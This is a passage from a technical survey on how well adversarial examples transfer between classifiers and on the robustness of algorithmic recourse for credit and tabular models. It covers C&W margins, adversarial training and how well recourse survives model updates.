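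An adversarial example is transferable if it was computed on one model and also fools another. The 2025 review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* defines the transfer rate as the number of examples that fool the second model divided by the number that fooled the first. Validity after model change is the same kind of ratio, but it counts every approval, whether or not it is a mistake.

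#### Raising κ

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner tested whether adversarial examples with a larger margin, κ, transfer better between models. They computed examples on one model with κ between 0 and 40 and tried them on another. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly until κ reached 20, then stayed near 100%.

The margin can also be set too high. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated the test on handwritten digits, using a second network trained to resist attacks. Success peaked at nearly 98% for an average choice of target digit when κ was 50, then fell because examples that confident were hard to find even on the first network.

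In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds, then measured how often adversarial examples made for one fooled another. This is the test that most resembles retraining a model with a new seed. The table gives transfer rates and average L2 changes on CIFAR-10. ResNet18 and VGG11 are network architectures, and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) and Adam are the optimisers used for training.

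| Attack | ResNet18, SGD | VGG11, SGD | ResNet18, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 0 | 3.9% at 0.18 | 6.3% at 0.30 | 3.1% at 0.14 |
| DeepFool | 5.5% at 0.41 | 15.8% at 0.69 | 3.7% at 0.28 |
| C&W, κ = 30 | 82.9% at 0.99 | 95.1% at 1.19 | 25.1% at 0.27 |
| PGD | 89.9% at 1.41 | 58.6% at 1.57 | 98.2% at 1.43 |

Minimum-distance adversarial examples rarely transferred to other models. On the ResNet18 trained with SGD, raising C&W's confidence margin κ from 0 to 30 increased its transfer rate from 4% to 83%, but the examples were more than five times as far from the original inputs. Because the attack and the networks stayed the same, this is direct evidence that transfer depends on how far past the decision boundary the attack stops.

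Distance alone does not explain how often the attacks transferred, though. On VGG11, C&W with κ = 30 made smaller changes than PGD but transferred far more often. On the ResNet18 trained with Adam, it made slightly smaller changes than DeepFool but transferred about seven times as often.

The same κ can also correspond to very different distances on different models. Raising the logit by 30 took an L2 change of 0.99 on one ResNet18 and 0.27 on the other, presumably because the second network's logits are steeper. Doubling all the weights and the constant in the two-feature model likewise makes C&W with κ = 2 stop at a cost of 1.20 instead of 1.40. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on real computer vision services, calls the original parameter "scaling-sensitive" κ for this reason. It also found that transfer was closely related to the L2 size of the change, but not to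 the largest change in any pixel.

Raising κ seems to improve transfer less when the models are very different. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers with a range of architectures and found that a higher κ increased C&W's transfer only slightly. C&W still transferred less often than an iterative attack similar to PGD. The study used larger images than *TREND*, so architecture may not be the only reason their results differ.

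*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 vision models and found that adversarial examples transferred better to other models when they were made on adversarially trained networks, which learn from attacked images, than when they were made on ordinary ones.

#### Transfer on credit data

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how well attacks transfer between nine models on three tabular datasets, including LCLD, which contains accepted and rejected credit requests. Their attack first runs a version of PGD that respects constraints on the features, then an evolutionary search that tries many variations and keeps the best.

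The table shows the share of LCLD records from the attacked class that each model still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a more successful attack. VIME and STG are neural networks, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Model used to compute the change | Tested on random forest | Tested on XGBoost | Tested on VIME | Tested on STG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original records) | 64.6% | 67.9% | 67.1% | 66.0% |
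| VIME | 6.5% | 10.2% | 2.8% | 62.1% |
| XGBoost | 39.2% | 10.3% | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| STG | 55.4% | 58.5% | 56.4% | 52.6% |

Attacks transferred very unevenly between models. Changes computed on VIME fooled XGBoost as often as changes computed on XGBoost itself, but hardly affected STG. They also fooled the random forest more often than a direct attack, which left it 27.5% accurate. Tree models have no usable gradients, so the direct attack had to rely on the evolutionary search, which may explain why it did worse.

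Djilani and colleagues gave every attack the same maximum change and did not vary κ, so their results do not compare minimum-distance examples with confident ones. The closest evidence on tabular data is Dutta and colleagues' test on HELOC, where raising the required approval probability from 50% to 70% tripled validity after retraining.

Another test was closer to a model update. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers already trained on artificial tables. They use a set of labelled records, called the context, for each prediction instead of training on a lender's data, so changing those records is a little like retraining. An attacker with only a tenth of the context, or with a new sample from the same data, could compute attacks that transferred. On LCLD, the new sample worked better than the exact context.

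#### Why transfer is not the same as surviving an update

An attacker who relies on transfer may know nothing about the target model, which may have a different architecture and training data. A lender's updated model usually has the same features and much of the same data as the old one. Recourse should therefore tend to stay valid after a small update more often than attacks transfer between unrelated models, but the results for VIME show that the type of model alone does not determine carry-over.

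Ravikumar and colleagues counted only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack. Recourse studies usually have no such filter, so an updated model may accept some applicants it would have approved even if they had changed nothing.

Whether the change affects the correct classification matters even more. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so a second accurate network is likely to classify it correctly, and the attack then fails to transfer. An applicant who earns more may really be a better risk, in which case a second accurate model is likely to approve her. The transfer rates of 3% to 6% for C&W with κ = 0 therefore poorly predict how often recourse stays valid after retraining. The rise in transfer rates with κ is more relevant because it shows the effect of extra margin when the attack stays the same.

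### Using C&W to test recourse

The C&W attack can also measure how fragile an existing recommendation is. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022) looked for the smallest disturbance to a person's features that would make the recommended recourse fail. The model and the recommended change stay fixed, but the person's starting features differ slightly, for example because her working hours have fallen since she applied.

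An arbitrarily small disturbance can provably make the lowest-cost recourse fail. Suppose the lowest-cost recourse for the applicant earning €28,000 is a €1,000 raise, and that the same raise would also work for someone earning €10 less. A salary of €28,990 must then be enough, so the applicant needs a raise of only €990, and €1,000 was not the lowest cost.

The theorem requires a strictly convex cost, and the L1 norm is not strictly convex. However, the argument needs only that a smaller change has a lower cost and that an applicant can always make a smaller version of a change. Actionable Recourse can avoid the result because its listed values may force the applicant to go beyond the boundary.

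Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, Adult, South German Credit, bail records from North Carolina and partly artificial loan data. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks, and generated recourse with the method of Wachter and colleagues or a causal version of it. In the causal version, changing one feature also changes the features that depend on it, so a higher income also raises savings. They then ran the C&W attack on each recommendation because it had worked better than PGD, DeepFool and a one-step attack.

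The smallest disturbances that invalidated the recourse ranged from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ standard deviations of a feature. On Adult, the standard deviation of age is 13.6 years, so disturbances in age alone would range from about 50 days down to seven minutes. Recourse was especially fragile for logistic regression because the search can find the true minimum there, which lies on the decision boundary.

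In a linear model without causal links, the smallest disturbance is the distance from the counterfactual back to the boundary. The test therefore measures this margin, but not how often a retrained model would reject the applicant.

C&W is also a stricter test than an average over random errors, because it searches for the most harmful direction. Suppose a linear model gives an applicant a margin of 0.05. A disturbance of length 0.1 in the worst direction invalidates her recourse. A disturbance of the same length in a random direction does so a third of the time with two features, but only about 1% of the time with 20, because most directions then run nearly parallel to the boundary. Recourse can therefore fail the worst-case test and still survive nearly all random errors, though recourse with no margin does badly on both tests.

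Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues provide an exact remedy for linear models. The search must aim for a logit of ε‖w‖ to protect against every disturbance of up to ε in L2 distance, again without causal links. In the two-feature model with ε = 0.1, the target logit is 0.5, which raises the cost from 1.00 to 1.10. When they ran C&W on recourse protected this way, every disturbance that invalidated it was only slightly larger than ε, so the remedy did not add more cost than the protection required.

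For neural networks, their method protected recourse against disturbances of up to 0.01, but some recourse failed at 0.1 and 0.5. The method searches for the worst disturbance while it generates the recourse, and on a network this search can miss it. The final C&W test can also miss harmful disturbances, so it can prove that recourse is fragile but not that it is safe.

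## Changing the model or the cost measure instead of the search method

A lender can try to improve recourse without replacing its search method by changing the model or how the search measures cost. Leemann and colleagues tested both changes with the simulated experts from their six-method comparison. They base their claim that the model often matters more than the choice between recourse and attack methods on these experiments. Other studies show that a more robust model can raise the cost of recourse and make it harder to find.

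### Weighting the features in the cost

Leemann and colleagues wanted the search to change features that affect the true outcome, such as salary, and to leave alone those that don't, such as pets. They measured cost as the sum of sᵢδᵢ², where δᵢ is the change in feature i and sᵢ is a weight that makes the feature cheap or expensive to change. In a linear model with coefficients wᵢ, the lowest-cost change is then proportional to wᵢ/sᵢ. Nobody knows for certain which features matter, but those with large coefficients are more likely to, so Leemann and colleagues convert each coefficient into a probability pᵢ that the feature matters. Relative to the L2 length of the change, the expected amount that goes into relevant features is largest when each feature changes in proportion to pᵢ, which requires

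sᵢ = |wᵢ| / pᵢ

In the loan model, salary has a coefficient of 1 and pets have 0.5. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3. The weights then change the shortest route to the boundary from €800 and 0.4 of a pet to €857 and 0.29 of a pet. The difference is small because an ordinary L2 cost already puts most of the change into the features with large coefficients. The weights also depend on the model's own coefficients, so they can't correct a model that relies heavily on pets.

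Leemann and colleagues compared these weights with three alternatives, including the ordinary L2 cost, on SCFE, DiCE, C&W and PGD. Their weights usually gave the least adversarial recourse, except with C&W on HELOC and German Credit, but the gains were small. For DiCE on the law school admission data, the differences between cost functions were not statistically significant.

Setting each weight to the square of the coefficient produced the most adversarial recourse. This weighting steers the search towards the features the model uses least. In the loan model, the recommendation would be €500 and one pet.

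### Cleaner labels and adversarial training

To test the effect of accuracy, Leemann and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the original labels and on a copy of the data with 25% of the labels flipped at random. They chose logistic regression so that a more jagged decision boundary could not explain the result. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but applicants needed more retries before the experts agreed with the model, across datasets and methods.

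Some of those retries may have come from the search settings. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random turns a true approval probability of 80% into 65% and roughly halves the slope of the logit near the boundary. SCFE with a fixed λ then stops further short of the boundary. If every coefficient and the constant in the loan model were half as large, SCFE with λ = 0.1 would cover 76% of the distance to the boundary instead of 93%, and the applicant would need three retries instead of one just to cross the model's own boundary. DiCE's hinge has the opposite problem, because a logit of 1 would lie further past the boundary. Stopping short therefore probably can't explain a result that held for every method.

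Leemann and colleagues also used adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst-case version of each record, and let each feature move by up to 0.2. The non-adversarial share rose clearly on the admission data and less on the other three datasets, although most methods still improved.

A linear model shows why this could work. If an attacker can move every feature by up to ε, the worst attack lowers the score for the correct label by

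ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Training therefore penalises every coefficient and tends to set the coefficients of features that help little with prediction to zero. With ε = 0.2, the penalty in the loan model is 0.3, and the pets coefficient accounts for a third of it. Suppose training removes pets and leaves f(x) = salary − 29. The applicant earning €28,000 can no longer get approved by reporting more pets, so the model agrees with the experts more often. But she now needs to earn the full €1,000 more, at an L2 cost of 1.00 instead of 0.89.

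These experiments suggest that the model matters, but they don't establish that it matters more than the search method. Leemann and colleagues published plots without effect sizes. They also tested accuracy on logistic regressions by counting retries, whereas the six-method comparison used neural networks and measured shares of agreement.

### What a robust model costs applicants

*On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) measures recourse on models trained with eight radii from 0 to 0.3. It uses logistic regressions and neural networks on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, and generates recourse with SCFE, C-CHVAE, Growing Spheres and ROAR.

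The cost of recourse rose with the radius on all three datasets, and SCFE's cost rose more smoothly than that of C-CHVAE or Growing Spheres. Krishna and colleagues show the increases only in plots, so there is no percentage to compare with other studies. On Adult, at a radius of 0.3, making the network deeper or wider hardly changed the gap between the robust and ordinary models.

Base validity, the share of recourse that the model itself accepts, fell as the radius grew and averaged about zero above a radius of 0.2. The searches may have missed recourse that existed, because Krishna and colleagues limited how long each one could run. Suppose a search can move the loan applicant by at most 0.95. It reaches the boundary of the ordinary model, at 0.89, but not that of the model without pets, at 1.00. The search fails on the second model even though the boundary is only 12% farther away.

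With a large enough radius, recourse can disappear. In a logistic regression, the penalty eventually pushes every coefficient to zero, and the model then gives everyone the same decision. The results don't separate people whose recourse was outside the search range from people who had none.

#### What the bounds add

Krishna and colleagues also derived limits on how much the cost of SCFE can differ between an ordinary and a robust model. For linear models, the limit is

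|cost on ordinary model − cost on robust model| ≤ λ(2‖w‖ + Δ) / (‖w‖(‖w‖ − Δ))

Here w holds the ordinary model's coefficients, and Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the two sets of coefficients. Δ increases with the training radius, the number of features and the length of training. The inequality limits the gap in both directions, so the finding that robust models have the higher cost comes from the experiments.

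The bound is also wrong because it uses the SCFE formula from the 2021 preprint by Pawelczyk and colleagues, which makes the change λ times its correct length. In the loan example, removing pets moves the coefficients by 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the bound on the cost difference is then 0.04, but the actual difference is 0.10.

Removing the extra λ makes the bound too loose to be useful. If the applicant needs to raise her logit by 1, the corrected limit on the difference between the two costs is at least their sum, and the difference between two positive numbers is always less than their sum. The paper's bound for very wide neural networks uses the correct formula and has the same weakness. Krishna and colleagues found no violations on the Adult dataset, but a bound this loose would be hard to violate.

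They also give a condition under which an ordinary model should assign its recourse at least as high an approval probability as a robust model does. The proof assumes this conclusion and derives the condition from it, so meeting the condition does not guarantee the conclusion.

### A separate radius for each record

Adversarial training with a fixed radius is meant to protect everyone equally. If it succeeds at a radius of 0.2, no rejected applicant can get approved by changing features by less than 0.2 each. An applicant who was €100 short under the ordinary model would then be at least €200 short.

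Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, tested two methods that let the protected distance vary:

- Instance-adaptive adversarial training (AAT) gives each training record its own radius. The radius grows when an attack on that record fails and shrinks when one succeeds.
- Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) pushes the boundary away from correctly classified records, but only until each reaches a maximum distance.

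On each of the Adult, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit datasets, they trained an ordinary network, one network with each adaptive method, and four with fixed radii from 0.05 to 0.2. They then used SCFE, Growing Spheres and C-CHVAE to find recourse for 1,000 rejected people per network.

Recourse cost less under both adaptive methods than under fixed-radius training. With MMA, the cost was close to the ordinary network's, as was the share of people who could get approved by changing each feature by less than 0.05. MMA also kept accuracy steady, while AAT reduced it about as much as a fixed radius between 0.05 and 0.1 did. The results therefore support the claim in the paper's title better for MMA than for AAT.

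Networks trained with a fixed radius had higher costs than the adaptive ones but resisted attacks within that radius better. Their resistance dropped more sharply beyond it.

MMA's results are also hard to reconcile. Hardy and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on MMA networks than on ordinary ones, yet people were about equally far from the boundary on both. The attack success rate at a given radius is the share of people within that radius of the boundary, so a lower rate should mean that people are farther from it. Perhaps MMA mostly protects people whom the model already approves. They are included in the attack tests but not in the cost of recourse, and on Give Me Some Credit 93% of people have the favourable label. Hardy and colleagues call the low cost unintuitive and leave it for further research.

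The two papers are consistent, because Hardy and colleagues also found that training with a fixed radius raises the cost of recourse. Krishna and colleagues tested only fixed radii, up to 0.3, and counted failed searches. Hardy and colleagues stopped at 0.2 and reported average costs without the share of searches that succeeded, so their results don't show whether adaptive training also prevents the fall in base validity.

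### Training on counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Training* reuses intermediate search points as adversarial examples and also trains the network on the finished counterfactuals. It pairs each counterfactual with a real record that has the desired label, then raises the network's score for the real record and lowers it for the counterfactual. This makes unrealistic shortcuts to approval less likely to work. The comparison ignores differences in features that people can't change, such as age. This should teach the network to rely on other features.

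The table compares these networks with ordinary ones on the four real tabular datasets. California Housing describes housing districts. The cost changes cover only counterfactuals that the network accepted.

| Dataset | Cost, all features free | Cost, age fixed | Base validity, all features free | Base validity, age fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5% higher (not significant) | 4% lower (not significant) | 99% → 68% | 99% → 70% |
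| California Housing | 33% higher | 44% lower | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Credit card default | 27% lower | 18% higher | 100% → 72% | 100% → 74% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 22% higher | 66% lower | 100% → 94% | 100% → 97% |

Across all nine datasets, which include four artificial ones and handwritten digits, the average cost rose by 2% when all features were free, and average base validity fell from 94% to 91%. When some features were fixed, the average cost fell by 18% and average base validity fell from 89% to 83%. With all features free, validity on one artificial dataset rose from 51% to 100%. Without that dataset, the average fell from nearly 100% to 90%.

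The cost figures leave out failed searches, so they probably understate the cost where many searches failed. On the credit card data with all features free to change, 28% of searches on the new network found nothing. If the people whose searches failed needed the largest changes, leaving them out would account for some of the 27% reduction in cost. The paper notes that longer searches could raise validity.

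Reduced reliance on age does not explain the drop in cost well either. On Give Me Some Credit, where the cost fell most, the network's measured sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit card data, sensitivity fell from 0.20 to zero, but the cost rose.

The gain in robustness was much more consistent. When attackers could change each feature by up to 0.1, the new networks stayed far more accurate than ordinary ones, some of which fell to almost zero accuracy. Accuracy on unaltered data changed little, except on Give Me Some Credit, where it dropped substantially.

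### Agreeing with the experts and surviving an update

A robust model could make recourse agree with the true label more often, or make it more likely to stay valid after a model update. Recourse can do one without the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

The direct evidence on true labels comes from Leemann and colleagues' simulated experts. Two of the other studies offer indirect support. Hardy and colleagues found that recourse ended closer to real people with the desired outcome under adaptive training than under fixed-radius training. In *Counterfactual Training*, the average distance from counterfactuals to real records with the desired outcome fell by about 10% on three of the four tabular datasets and hardly changed on Adult. Being close to people who repaid their loans makes repayment more likely, but neither study checked the counterfactuals' true labels.

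None of these three studies tested recourse on retrained models. In theory, adversarial training doesn't protect recourse from a search that stops at the boundary, because the counterfactual still has no margin. It might help recourse that goes past the boundary. Meyer, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift*, cite several studies, including one by Black and colleagues, in which smoother models gave explanations that were more stable when the model changed. Adversarial training could have a similar effect, because it limits how much a model's output can vary near each training record.

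On COMPAS, however, Krishna and colleagues found that SCFE's recourse became less robust as they made the neural network more robust. They don't say what kind of disturbance they used, so the result may concern robustness to small errors in carrying out recourse rather than to retraining.

VeriTraCER, a training method from Meyer and colleagues, directly helps recourse survive a model update because it guards against changes to the model's weights instead of its inputs. It trains a classifier together with a second network that generates counterfactuals. For each counterfactual, it calculates an upper limit on the loss under any model whose weights differ from the classifier's by at most a set amount and which makes the same decision about the original person. Both networks are trained to reduce that limit.

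Their example shows why the choice of model matters. Three equally accurate linear models have the form x₁ − x₂ + b, with b equal to −1.5, −2 or −2.5. A person at (4, 1) needs to bring the score down to 0, and a model update can shift each coefficient and the constant by up to 2.

| Constant b | Nearest counterfactual that survives every such update | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | None | – |
| −2 | (0, 0) | 5 |
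| −2.5 | (0, 0.5) | 4.5 |

If the lender has already chosen the model with b = −1.5, no search method can find recourse that stays valid under every update of that size. With b = −2.5, the person gets that guarantee at a lower cost than with b = −2.

Meyer and colleagues report that VeriTraCER's counterfactuals were provably robust to small updates. They were about as robust as those of the best existing methods under new random seeds, the removal of a single training record and shifts in the data. The proof covers these larger changes only if the weights stay within the set limit.
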